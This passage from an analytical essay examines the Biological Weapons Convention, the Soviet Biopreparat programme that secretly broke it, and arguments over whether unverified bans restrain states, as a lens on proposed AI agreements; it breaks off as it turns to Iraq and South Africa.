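# The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence about unverified AI agreements

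## The 1972 ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, which are bacteria, viruses or toxins prepared for use against people, animals or crops. It opened for signature in April 1972, came into force in March 1975 and now has more than 180 member states. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it. At about the same time, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme, which became the largest any state has built. They hid the programme for the next two decades, much of it inside a nominally civilian agency called Biopreparat.

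The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each state promised not to build weapons it could build, and the others had to take its word. Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty, and people on opposite sides of that debate now cite the Soviet case. Some of their disagreements depend on details from the 1970s, such as who left inspections out of the treaty and when the Soviet programme became illegal.

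### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925, the first international rule against germ warfare, was a response to the gas attacks of the First World War. It forbade the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". The original proposal covered only gas, and Poland suggested adding germs, according to Tuzmukhamedov's (2021) legal history for the United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The Protocol came into force on 8 February 1928. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), most countries and legal scholars now regard it as customary law, which binds even states that never joined.

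The Protocol banned the use of these weapons but not their design, manufacture or storage. When the Soviet Union joined in 1928, it attached a reservation that made its obligation depend on how other states behaved. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the result as a promise not to strike first. Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defence commissar, said in a speech of February 1938 that the country stood by the agreement, but that if enemies used such weapons it was "fully prepared" to use them too, on the aggressor's soil. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that his colleagues thought the remark a gross indiscretion because it amounted to admitting that the weapons existed. Even so, the Soviet Union broke no treaty by having a biological arsenal before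 1975.

Britain set out to close the gap. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, its disarmament minister, suggested to the multinational disarmament committee in Geneva that it deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, on which agreement looked much further off. A year later he tabled a full draft treaty. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected because they wanted one treaty to cover both.

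On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological programme, which was intended to produce usable weapons rather than vaccines and other defences. His advisers had judged the weapons to be of little military value. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Historians at the State Department describe the announcement as meant to prepare the way for Senate ratification of the Geneva Protocol and for a new convention on biological weapons.

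### How the treaty came to have no inspections

Verification, the agreed procedures by which parties check that the others are keeping a treaty, was already common in arms control by the late 1960s. The BWC has nothing comparable to the three arrangements Tuzmukhamedov cites from those years. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America created its own agency. The first American-Soviet agreements on strategic missiles let each side monitor the other with satellites and radar, without entering its territory.

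The usual explanation for the treaty's lack of inspections is that Britain proposed them, Moscow refused to sign unless they were removed, and London and Washington gave way. Samore (2021), who handled the treaty in the Clinton White House, gives this account in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty but nobody is checking*. In his testimony *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014), one of the two leading historians of the programme, also lists on-site verification among the British provisions that the superpowers deleted.

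CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, reproduces the British draft convention of 10 July 1969. The draft contains no duty to declare facilities and no routine visits. Eleven days after Mulley tabled it, an MP asked him in the House of Commons about acting before a complaint rather than after one. According to Hansard (1969), the official record of debates, he answered that the nature of the weapons made it "impossible" to have an advance inspection that would guarantee against illicit manufacture.

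Britain proposed investigating complaints by two routes. A state that believed it was under biological attack could go to the UN Secretary-General, who would have standing authority from the Security Council to investigate at once. A state that merely suspected another of making or keeping the weapons would have to go to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Council, could have vetoed that request. Even if adopted unchanged, the British draft would therefore have given no one a way to inspect a secret Soviet weapons plant over Moscow's objection.

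On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union changed its position and, with six allies, submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. Guhin, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, told the White House the same day that this was a substantial shift towards the American view, and that the Soviets apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol before long. A few weeks later Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, compared the British and Soviet drafts for the president in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He wrote that neither provided for on-site verification, and that Washington did not mind because inspections could work only if they were extremely intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and the weapons were of doubtful use anyway. Every agency therefore considered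 complaint procedures the only achievable system "and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

That "hence" depends on the second reason. A system is adequate if the weapon is so unattractive that hardly anyone will want to cheat, not just because nothing better is available. The Americans had come to see biological weapons that way and seem to have assumed that others would too.

Soviet hostility to inspection was still relevant. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, report that American officials thought Moscow unlikely to accept on-site checks of any kind, and that James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement". The expected refusal may well have discouraged stronger proposals. But the British and American governments also had their own objections, which they recorded before the Soviet Union had bargained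 anything away.

The Soviet redraft dropped Britain's explicit ban on use and, with it, the Secretary-General's power to investigate an alleged attack. It also dropped the British ban on research aimed at producing weapons. During the committee's 1971 sessions, ten delegations, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Brazil, suggested stronger procedures to ensure that parties complied, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971). On 5 August the Soviet bloc and the United States submitted identical texts, and after some amendment Britain joined them as a sponsor. In the Commons that November, the minister Joseph Godber called the result "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and warned that reopening the wording could mean losing the treaty. His reply, in Hansard (1971), shows that Britain had put its effort into making sure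 the treaty covered use. The UN General Assembly approved the text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

### What the treaty forbids, and what a suspicious party can do

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, make, keep or obtain germs or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban extends to munitions and any other hardware built to spread them in war or for another hostile end. Because the promise applies "in any circumstances", it rules out the old Geneva reservation, so a party may not keep a stock for retaliation.

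The article judges material by its purpose, with no list of banned organisms and no permitted maximum. A laboratory may grow the anthrax bacterium to make a vaccine, but growing the same culture for a bomb is a violation. Equipment and knowledge that serve both peaceful and hostile ends are called dual-use, and they are common in biology. Samore notes that plants making vaccines, antibiotics, vitamins or biological pesticides can also make weapons agents, that a weapons plant can be fairly small and lightly staffed, and that permitted work on defences usually requires handling the dangerous organisms themselves. Whether an activity is lawful therefore often depends on intent, which an inspector cannot see. Negotiators noticed the risk in 1971. When the Netherlands and Italy proposed adding the word "protective" to the list of permitted purposes, the American and Soviet delegations both stated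 on record that the addition gave no basis for evading the treaty.

Article II required each party to destroy its banned stocks and equipment, or turn them to peaceful use, within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. For the original members that meant by late December 1975. Canada and Morocco wanted states to report formally that they had done so. The final text does not require this, although the Soviet and American delegations called on parties to give notice that they had complied.

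A party that suspects a breach has two options. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems, directly or through the United Nations. If that fails, Article VI allows a complaint to the Security Council, supported by evidence, and the Council may then open an investigation. Permanent members can veto that investigation, because the 1971 text removed the one route around the veto that Britain had proposed. A complaint against the Soviet Union could therefore proceed only with Soviet consent, and the same is true of complaints against the United States, Britain, France and China.

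Without inspectors, states depend on national intelligence for evidence of a violation, gathered from their own satellites, intercepts, agents and defectors. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange data on their research centres and biological defence programmes, but those exchanges include only what each government chooses to declare.

The treaty also has a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet Union never used. Article XIII lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, provided it notifies the other parties and the Security Council and explains its reasons for leaving.

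### The first Soviet programme, 1928 to about 1972

Zilinskas divides the Soviet effort into two generations. The first began with a secret military decree in 1928, after Yakov Fishman, head of the Red Army's chemical weapons agency, argued in a report that germ warfare was feasible. This generation used organisms as they occur in nature, including those that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia and, later, smallpox. The programme survived Stalin's purges, which killed or imprisoned many of its scientists, and the German invasion, which forced its main institute to move twice before it settled in Kirov. Two more military institutes opened after the war, at Sverdlovsk in the Urals and at Zagorsk near Moscow. The army tested its weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. From the early 1950s, the 7th Directorate of the General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body, ran the work under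 General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor.

By the late 1960s this programme was in poor shape. Stalin and Khrushchev had made the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics official doctrine, which set Soviet biology back a generation, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in Biopreparat, recalled that the military command considered shutting the programme down. So while Britain was drafting a ban on biological weapons, it is not clear that the Soviet army was committed to keeping its own.

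### The second programme and its civilian cover

The second generation began with a decision that Zilinskas dates to between 1969 and 1971. It aimed to apply new genetic engineering techniques to weapons. Ambitious scientists, the military's fear of falling behind American technology and disbelief in Nixon's announcement all appear to have contributed. The General Staff abolished the 7th Directorate and created a 15th Directorate to run the new effort. Smirnov headed the new directorate until 1985.

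The 15th Directorate directly controlled the three military institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk. The programme's second arm, Biopreparat, was new. On paper it was a civilian enterprise in the Soviet microbiological industry, which produced medicines, food supplements and animal feed on a large scale. But it answered to the 15th Directorate, and the Ministry of Defence was the only customer for its weapons work. Its sites included the Vektor institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to NTI, Biopreparat had about 38 facilities in 1990, some of which did no weapons work, and its genuine pharmaceutical research helped to hide the weapons work. The cover of a whole civilian industry also let Soviet weapons scientists take up genetic engineering and meet Western colleagues without attracting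 much suspicion.

The Ministry of Agriculture also took part, working on diseases of crops and livestock, and the Ministry of Health reportedly ran a small programme that served the KGB, the security service. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the four components, besides the island test site. Seven or eight of these were reserve factories, designed to begin producing weapons agents in large amounts within a year if the leadership expected a major war. These factories did not need to hold weapons in peacetime, so even a visitor who got inside might have found little evidence of their purpose.

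The organisers limited what each person knew about the programme as carefully as they hid it from other countries. It had a higher secrecy classification than the nuclear programme because, as Zilinskas explains, it was about to become illegal, unlike the nuclear programme. Even senior members of the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, did not know its full extent.

The programme achieved less than its size would suggest. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 it had fully tested 13 agents together with their means of delivery, but its stockpile contained only conventional strains and none of the engineered ones that had justified the expansion. He also found no evidence for the often repeated claim that the Soviet Union had biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. Its aircraft could have reached Europe and China, but Alaska was the only part of the United States within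 their range.

### Conflicting dates and staff numbers

Writers date the founding of the second programme, or of Biopreparat, anywhere from 1971 to 1974, mostly because they are dating different events. A top-secret edict in 1971 made military biotechnology a priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval of the whole expansion at the very end of that year. Zilinskas uses 1972 as the approximate start of the second generation. NTI prefers 1973, when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev issued a secret decree launching the main weapons plan, codenamed Ferment or Enzymes. Another edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, and that summer Biopreparat took over existing factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk.

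On Leitenberg's chronology, the Soviet leadership approved the expansion within weeks of the General Assembly's vote and about three months before signing the treaty. If the later dates are right, it signed first and expanded the programme afterwards. On any of these dates, the programme was under way by March 1975, when the Soviet Union ratified the BWC and its obligations took full effect. Leitenberg dates the violation from that year. The Soviet government therefore did not join in good faith and change its mind later.

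The staff figures vary for a similar reason. NTI estimates that Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000 people, about 9,000 of them key scientists and engineers, with some 15,000 more in the military institutes and 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture. A figure of about 30,000 therefore usually covers Biopreparat alone, and one above 50,000 covers the whole complex. NTI gives a total of 65,000, which is the sum of the upper estimates. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives the same total for scientists and support staff together. These totals include Biopreparat employees who made ordinary medicines. Far fewer people had rare and dangerous skills. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) puts Biopreparat's experts on deadly pathogens at between 1,000 and 2,000.

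### How the history is known

The evidence for this comes mainly from people who worked on the civilian side of the programme. Two of them defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, in 1992. Alibek published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999, and Domaradskij, who stayed in Russia, published *Biowarrior* in 2003. Almost none of the evidence comes from Soviet military records, which remain closed. The officers who ran the programme have never discussed it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive, and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about it.

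The standard work is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's summary of the book, they spent about a decade on it and interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people. They learned far more from these interviews than from declassified Western intelligence, which they judged thin before 1972 and often of dubious value in the decade after. Leitenberg also draws on Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that became available in 2006. These show what the political leadership knew in those years, but not what the General Staff intended when the programme began.

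Biopreparat's institutes are fairly well documented, but the military's plans for using the weapons and the original decision to build them are not. Biopreparat's people lacked the clearance to know about either and picked up what they could from military colleagues. Some of the evidence is therefore second-hand. For example, Pasechnik described a memorandum of about 1970 in which the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov urged the party leadership to apply genetic engineering to weapons, but he had not read it and knew only the gist from friends at the Academy of Sciences. Leitenberg and Zilinskas warn of "large gaps in our understanding" and count the programme's purpose among the open questions.

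There is no serious doubt that the programme existed and was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, and scientists who left and scientists who stayed agree on this in their testimony. Under Vladimir Putin, however, Russia withdrew the admission, and it now officially maintains that the Soviet Union did only the defensive research that the BWC allows. Whether all the offensive work stopped after 1992 is unknown. Foreign inspectors have never had access to the three military institutes.

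### Timeline, 1969 to 1992

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 1969 | Britain tables a draft treaty on biological weapons in Geneva. |
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon ends the American offensive programme. |
| 30 March 1971 | The Soviet Union drops its demand for a joint chemical and biological treaty and tables its own biological draft. |
| 5 August 1971 | The Soviet bloc and the United States submit identical texts. |
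| End of 1971 | The Soviet leadership approves the expansion of its weapons programme (Leitenberg's date). |
| 10 April 1972 | The BWC opens for signature, and the Soviet Union signs. |
| 1973 | Brezhnev issues the secret decree that launches the Ferment plan. |
| 26 March 1975 | The BWC comes into force. |
| 1979 | Anthrax escapes from the military plant at Sverdlovsk and kills at least 66 people. |
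| 1989 | Pasechnik defects to Britain. |
| Spring 1990 | The United States and Britain privately confront Moscow. |
| 1992 | Yeltsin admits that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme and, in April, bans such work by decree. |

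## The case that unchecked promises fail when the weapon is valued

American defence conservatives were the main champions of the sceptical reading. From the early 1980s they cited the BWC as one of a series of agreements that, in their view, had restrained the United States and nobody else. They rarely argued from the BWC alone and did not set the argument out formally, but their writings contain every step of it:

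1. A state that values a weapon will break a promise not to build it if it expects to get away with it.
2. The BWC gave the other parties no means of catching a state that broke it.
3. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons and expanded its programme as it signed.
4. So a promise of this kind binds only the states that would have abstained anyway.

The fourth statement, the conclusion, more or less follows from the first two. The Soviet programme is the evidence that those two describe how states behave.

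### Who made the argument

The first premise is older than the treaty. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Fred Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a government from cheating only if it also expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. Those consequences could include hostile world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military steps to restore the position that country would have held without the agreement, and measures that went further. Ikle wrote this more than a decade before the Soviet leadership expanded its programme, so the sceptics can fairly say that he did not devise the theory to fit the case.

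Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, updated Ikle's argument in the summer of 1983 in an article called "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?". Ronald Reagan's national security adviser recommended it to the president that October, and it survives in a White House file, the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop wrote that democracies had embraced arms control to ward off war, and that it had been "exploited by dictatorships as a means of increasing their capacity for waging war". Most of the article is about nuclear missiles, but Wallop also discusses the BWC. He thought Senator Joseph Biden contradicted himself by conceding that the Soviets were violating it while still strongly supporting SALT II, an unratified treaty on nuclear missiles.

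The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) stated that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive programme in violation of the treaty.

Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, put the second premise most bluntly. In October 1999 the Senate was about to consider a treaty banning nuclear tests, and Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, urged senators to reject it. He listed five arms control policies that he considered failures: the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the "nuclear freeze" resolution of the early 1980s, and the BWC. Under the heading "Trust But Do Not Verify" he called the BWC's lack of verification a "monumental flaw" that had "allowed the Soviet Union to violate the BWC at will".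 He made the fourth statement above about the test ban, writing that "it will only disarm the states that honor it".

Some sceptics thought inspectors would make little difference. Douglas Feith, a former Pentagon official, testified in April 1997 against the treaty banning chemical weapons, which provides for inspections. He said the weapons were so easy to make and hide that the United States could have no confidence of detecting cheating at all, let alone 50 or 90 per cent of the time (transcript in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). He warned that a ban that states could "sign cynically and violate without punishment" would damage the norm against the weapons. Spring similarly pointed to Iraq, where years of intrusive United Nations inspections had not produced a full account of the biological programme. He gave the BWC some credit for leaving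 no illusion that other countries were unable to cheat, whereas he expected the test ban's elaborate monitoring to persuade people that if no violation was reported, none had occurred.

### The argument as an inequality

Ikle's condition can be written in one line. A state cheats when

**G > p × C**

Here G is what the state expects to gain from the weapon, p is the chance that others catch the state before it has had most of that benefit, and C is what it loses if caught, including the weapon if it has to give that up. Pasechnik exposed the Soviet programme 14 years after the treaty came into force, which may have been too late.

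In an invented example, G is 10 and C is 40. If p is 0.1, the expected loss is 4, so cheating is worthwhile, but if p is 0.5, the expected loss rises to 20 and exceeds the gain. The break-even value of p is G divided by C, so cheating is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.25. The table varies these invented figures.

| Invented case | G | C | Cheating pays when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
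| The weapon is worth three times as much | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Other states react half as strongly | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Other states hardly react | 10 | 8 | any value, including certainty |
| The weapon is of little use | 1 | 40 | 0.025 |

Sceptics in the 1980s worried most about the fourth row, where C is smaller than G and even perfect detection deters nobody. Robin Ranger, a Heritage scholar, made this case in a November 1987 lecture on the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger, 1987). He gave the example of the Italian cruiser Gorizia, which put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar in 1936 after an accidental explosion. The British measured the ship and found that it was at least 10 per cent over the 10,000 tons the Washington Naval Treaty allowed. London wanted better relations with Italy and let the matter drop, so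 C was zero even though p was 1.

Ranger thought Washington was no better. Congress had voted almost unanimously that a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the missile defence treaty, but when a television interviewer asked Secretary of State George Shultz what the government did about it, he could only say, "We tell them that this is a violation." A secret American study of Soviet compliance, now in the Reagan Library, similarly found that proving a violation had rarely stopped it. The removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962 was a notable exception.

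Wallop's article offers an explanation for such weak reactions. Politicians who have staked their reputations on a treaty do not want to announce that it has failed, and doing so would oblige them to propose something more expensive and more frightening in its place. They usually also have another round of talks to protect, and allies who would rather not raise the subject. Richard Perle, another former Pentagon official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a treaty can also distort intelligence. An analyst who estimates a missile's range at 650 kilometres is normally just reporting a fact, but if a treaty sets the limit at 600, the same estimate starts a diplomatic crisis. If Perle was right, a ban can lower p as well as give a reason to care about it.

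G is harder to estimate, and much of the disagreement about the BWC is about how large it is. The American officials who accepted a treaty without inspections in 1971 were in effect betting that G was small for everyone, but the Soviet leadership evidently disagreed.

This argument risks being circular, because if cheating is the only evidence that a state valued the weapon, the first premise cannot be false. The Soviet record contains some independent evidence, such as the fear of falling behind American technology and the scale of the investment, but it is mixed, since the military command had considered closing the programme only a few years earlier.

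In *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, Spring (1991) added that G may depend on the treaty itself. Relying on bans could make the weapons more valuable to countries that ignored the bans, because everyone else would have given up the means to retaliate in kind. On this argument, a country that cheats gains more when the others comply more fully, as in the second row of the table. This fits the Soviet decision poorly, because Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had really stopped, so they can hardly have expected a monopoly.

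The inequality also shows a gap in the argument. The fourth statement says that an unverified promise binds only states that would have abstained anyway, but this is strictly true only if p or C is zero. Under the BWC p was low, but national intelligence kept it above zero. For the state in the last row, the weapon is worth 1, so without a treaty it builds the weapon. With a treaty and a p of 0.05, its expected loss is 2, which is more than the weapon is worth, so it abstains.

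A treaty can also lower G by forcing a cheater to work in secret, which is slow and expensive. Christopher Park, a recently retired State Department arms control expert, made a related point in 2025 when he said that inspections added to the BWC need not be perfect and only had to "raise the cost of cheating" (*Science*, reprinted as Portside's *Sunday Science*).

A more accurate fourth statement would be that an unverified promise restrains states with a mild interest in the weapon but not those that want it badly. The sceptics could easily accept this amendment, since they never worried about the mildly interested states.

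### What one broken treaty can prove

The sceptics' writings support two conclusions, one much weaker than the other. The weaker one is that a state can break a treaty of this kind on a huge scale for many years. The Soviet example alone establishes that, and supporters of arms control generally concede it. Spring quoted the Clinton administration's own arms control agency, which acknowledged in its annual report for 1997 that Soviet and Iraqi non-compliance had undermined confidence in the BWC.

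Sceptics usually want to draw conclusions about the next treaty as well, but one case is a poor guide because it cannot give a failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the states that joined the BWC wanted biological weapons and only the Soviet Union built them. The promise would then have failed one time in ten. If the Soviet Union was the only member that wanted them, the promise failed in the only case that tested it. The Soviet programme would look the same either way, so choosing between these possibilities requires knowing what the other members wanted and did. Defenders of the treaty base their case on those other members.

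Spring's list of five failures does not help the case, because he chose the entries for having failed. One of them, the nuclear freeze resolution, was never in force because the Senate rejected it in October 1983, so no state could have broken it.

A better reply is that the BWC was part of a pattern. Ranger claimed that for 65 years democratic America had kept its arms agreements while its authoritarian partners broke theirs, and Reagan sent Congress a series of reports on Soviet violations. In 1983 Wallop complained that government geophysicists had adopted a more lenient method of estimating the size of Soviet nuclear tests because the old one gave unwelcome answers. But *Crime and Punishment*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that favours arms control, reports that intrusive monitoring later disproved alleged violations over nuclear testing, though it describes the Soviet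 disregard for the BWC as blatant. The pattern was therefore weaker than it looked in the 1980s, and the BWC was an unusually clear case within it.

Sceptics also argue that the failure rate is irrelevant because only the worst offender matters. If a hundred states keep a ban but a hostile superpower breaks it with the largest germ warfare programme in history, 99 per cent compliance is little comfort to that superpower's neighbours. As Spring wrote in 1991, "There will always be a Saddam Hussein." I think this is the sceptics' best argument, since the danger from weapons of mass destruction is concentrated in a few hands. But it changes the question from how often promises fail to how much harm a failure does, and the existence of Biopreparat does not settle the second question.

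### Whether restraint by one side buys any safety

The strong conclusion is that a state gains no safety by giving up a weapon when its rival may be cheating. Someone can accept all four statements and still reject this conclusion, as Feith did for chemical weapons. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States should keep destroying its own stocks but stay out of the treaty, because destroying them made a moral statement without certifying that Iran or China had done the same.

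Spring went much further. If law-abiding countries disarmed, he wrote in 1991, "only outlaw nations will possess such weapons", and America would need some of its own to deter them. He wanted Washington to charge the violators formally before the Security Council and threaten to leave the BWC if they had not complied within a year. Meanwhile, it should seek an amendment allowing the Council's five permanent members, and perhaps a few countries with aggressive neighbours, to keep biological arsenals. Because the Soviet Union was a permanent member, the amendment would have legalised the Soviet arsenal he objected to.

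The four statements lead to Spring's position only if the cheating state's weapons also put the abstaining state in real danger. That is more plausible for Western Europe or China than for the United States, because Soviet aircraft carrying biological weapons could not reach most of the country.

The case also depends on the belief that only a weapon of the same kind can deter an attack. Spring argued this mainly about chemical weapons. Without them, he said, a president whose troops came under gas attack would have to choose between doing nothing and using nuclear weapons. Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the US Navy who had opposed SALT II, disagreed. In an article he submitted to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1997, he wrote that the threat of conventional retaliation had deterred Saddam Hussein from using gas in the Gulf War. In his view, chemical weapons did nothing for the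 United States that its other forces could not do, so a ban was "entirely about eliminating other people's weapons". If that also holds for biological weapons, a country that gives them up loses very little even when its rival cheats.

Finally, the strong conclusion assumes that one side's restraint does nothing to reduce what others build. Some sceptics thought restraint made matters worse. *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, published in 1986 by the Association of the United States Army, a private body that supports the service, argued that a 17-year halt in American production of chemical weapons had left Moscow with a large lead and little reason to bargain it away. The same could be true of biological weapons, but the argument leaves out third countries, which might have built such weapons if both superpowers had openly kept theirs.

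A treaty may restrain a rival somewhat even if the rival breaks it. In a footnote to his 1999 paper, Spring cited evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the missile defence treaty from the outset, then added that without it the Soviets "would almost certainly have undertaken a more ambitious national missile defense program". He did not ask whether the BWC had limited the Soviet germ weapons programme in the same way. The need for secrecy may have kept that programme smaller than an open one would have been, or the leadership may have built everything it wanted. The military records that might show which of these happened are still closed.

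## The case that the ban held back other states despite the Soviet breach

Defenders of the BWC point to the other countries that joined it, which sceptics discuss least. Twenty-two states had ratified the treaty when it came into force in 1975 (Wikipedia, *Biological Weapons Convention*), and it had 189 parties by November 2026 (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Many of these countries have armies, universities and vaccine plants and could have tried to build biological weapons, but few seem to have done so. On this view, the Soviet programme was a terrible exception, and the treaty deserves some credit for keeping such programmes rare.

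### What governments now say about the weapons

The argument is that a norm, a shared expectation that something is not done, can shape conduct without enforcement. Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that no state today claims that using biological weapons in war is legitimate. No state admits to having them, either. Governments were once more open about them. In 1938 Voroshilov threatened in a speech to retaliate with them, and until 1969 the United States ran an offensive programme that broke no treaty it had joined.

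Even Russia, which other governments accuse of cheating, now talks like a supporter of the ban. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, sent a video message to a seminar on the BWC. He described the treaty as the first binding agreement to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, and said that the military biological work some states do abroad raised serious questions, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026).

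Russia is also the only state that has used Article VI, which provides for formal complaints to the Security Council. Its 2022 complaint alleged that the United States was backing biological weapons work in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the charge and, according to Bijl, Cürük and Ding in *The INTENT Framework*, accused Moscow of using the treaty to spread disinformation. Moscow has not dropped the allegation. Feshchuk reports in *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии* that in June 2026 the general in charge of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops said newly published American intelligence documents proved a Ukrainian breach.

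A government that thought the ban no longer mattered would gain little by accusing others of breaking it, so Moscow presumably expects the charge to do some damage. But accusations take little effort to make, and secrecy about these weapons is older than the treaty. Voroshilov's colleagues thought his boast indiscreet 34 years before the BWC opened for signature. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review of the history of germ warfare, adds that some countries acknowledged their programmes only after ending them. Soviet concealment therefore does not, on its own, show that the treaty made Soviet leaders care about exposure.

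The Soviet state gave its second programme an exceptional secrecy rating because the ban was coming. This is better evidence that the treaty had an effect inside the Soviet state, although it did not stop the work.

### How many states have had programmes

How many governments built weapons matters more than what they say. The most thorough public count is W. Seth Carus's *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* (2017). Carus reviewed the open literature on suspected programmes, graded the evidence and tried to trace each claim to its origin. For example, an earlier dataset included Libya, so he tracked down the sources behind that entry, including some web pages that had since disappeared, to see what they had relied on. Such checking is necessary because people who compile lists of suspects can easily copy from one another.

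Carus concluded that 18 of the countries under suspicion had never had a programme and that three had considered one without going ahead. The other 23 had, probably had or possibly had a programme at some point. The number of active programmes rose from none in 1920 to possibly as many as eight in 1990. Most programmes were small, unsophisticated and short-lived. One study that Carus cites seems to imply that the technical side of Rhodesia's programme consisted of a scientist and perhaps one technician. He judged that only the Soviet Union and the United States could have caused casualties on the scale of nuclear weapons.

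Other counts use other categories. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay collection, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues give the same totals, 44 suspects and 23 programmes, but their introduction describes the 23 as countries that "had or likely had" a programme. This omits Carus's weakest grade, "possibly", and so makes the figure look firmer than it is. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says that at least 12 countries have had programmes. In September 1991 the *Guardian* reported that 11 countries were defying the ban, three more than Carus's upper figure for the previous year.

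The American government counts violations of the treaty, a narrower category. In its April 2025 report, the U.S. State Department (2025) found two countries in violation and had concerns about two more. These reports are a poor guide to trends. According to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the 2018 edition covered only Russia under the BWC, and the 2019 edition added other countries. A count based on those two editions would jump in a single year even if only the department's coverage had grown.

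| Source | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1915–2015 | 23 | Programmes that existed, probably existed or possibly existed |
| Carus | 1920 | 0 | Programmes active at the time |
| Carus | 1990 | up to 8 | Programmes active at the time, including possible ones |
| Bertherat and colleagues | Since 1915 | 23 | The first total above, described as "had or likely had" |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | All years | at least 12 | Countries that have had a programme |
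| *Guardian* | 1991 | 11 | Countries allegedly defying the ban |
| U.S. State Department | 2024 | 2, plus 2 of concern | Parties in violation, and parties whose compliance is in doubt |

The 1990 peak is a problem for the treaty's defenders, because if the ban had simply reduced the number of programmes, the number should not have been highest 15 years after the ban took effect. They can reply that eight is an upper limit, that the United Nations had about 160 members by then, many of them far more capable in microbiology than in 1972, and that one of the two really dangerous programmes had closed. These points show that the number was low compared with what was possible, but not that the treaty kept it low.

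There is also very little public evidence of a large biological weapons programme today, apart from the American charges against Russia. In 2021 slides for the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, part of the American defence department's university, Carus states that no public reporting shows any country maintaining one. Carus also stresses that little is publicly known about illicit work of any size.

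### Iraq and South Africa

Two other breaches are well documented, and the norm argument has to accommodate them.

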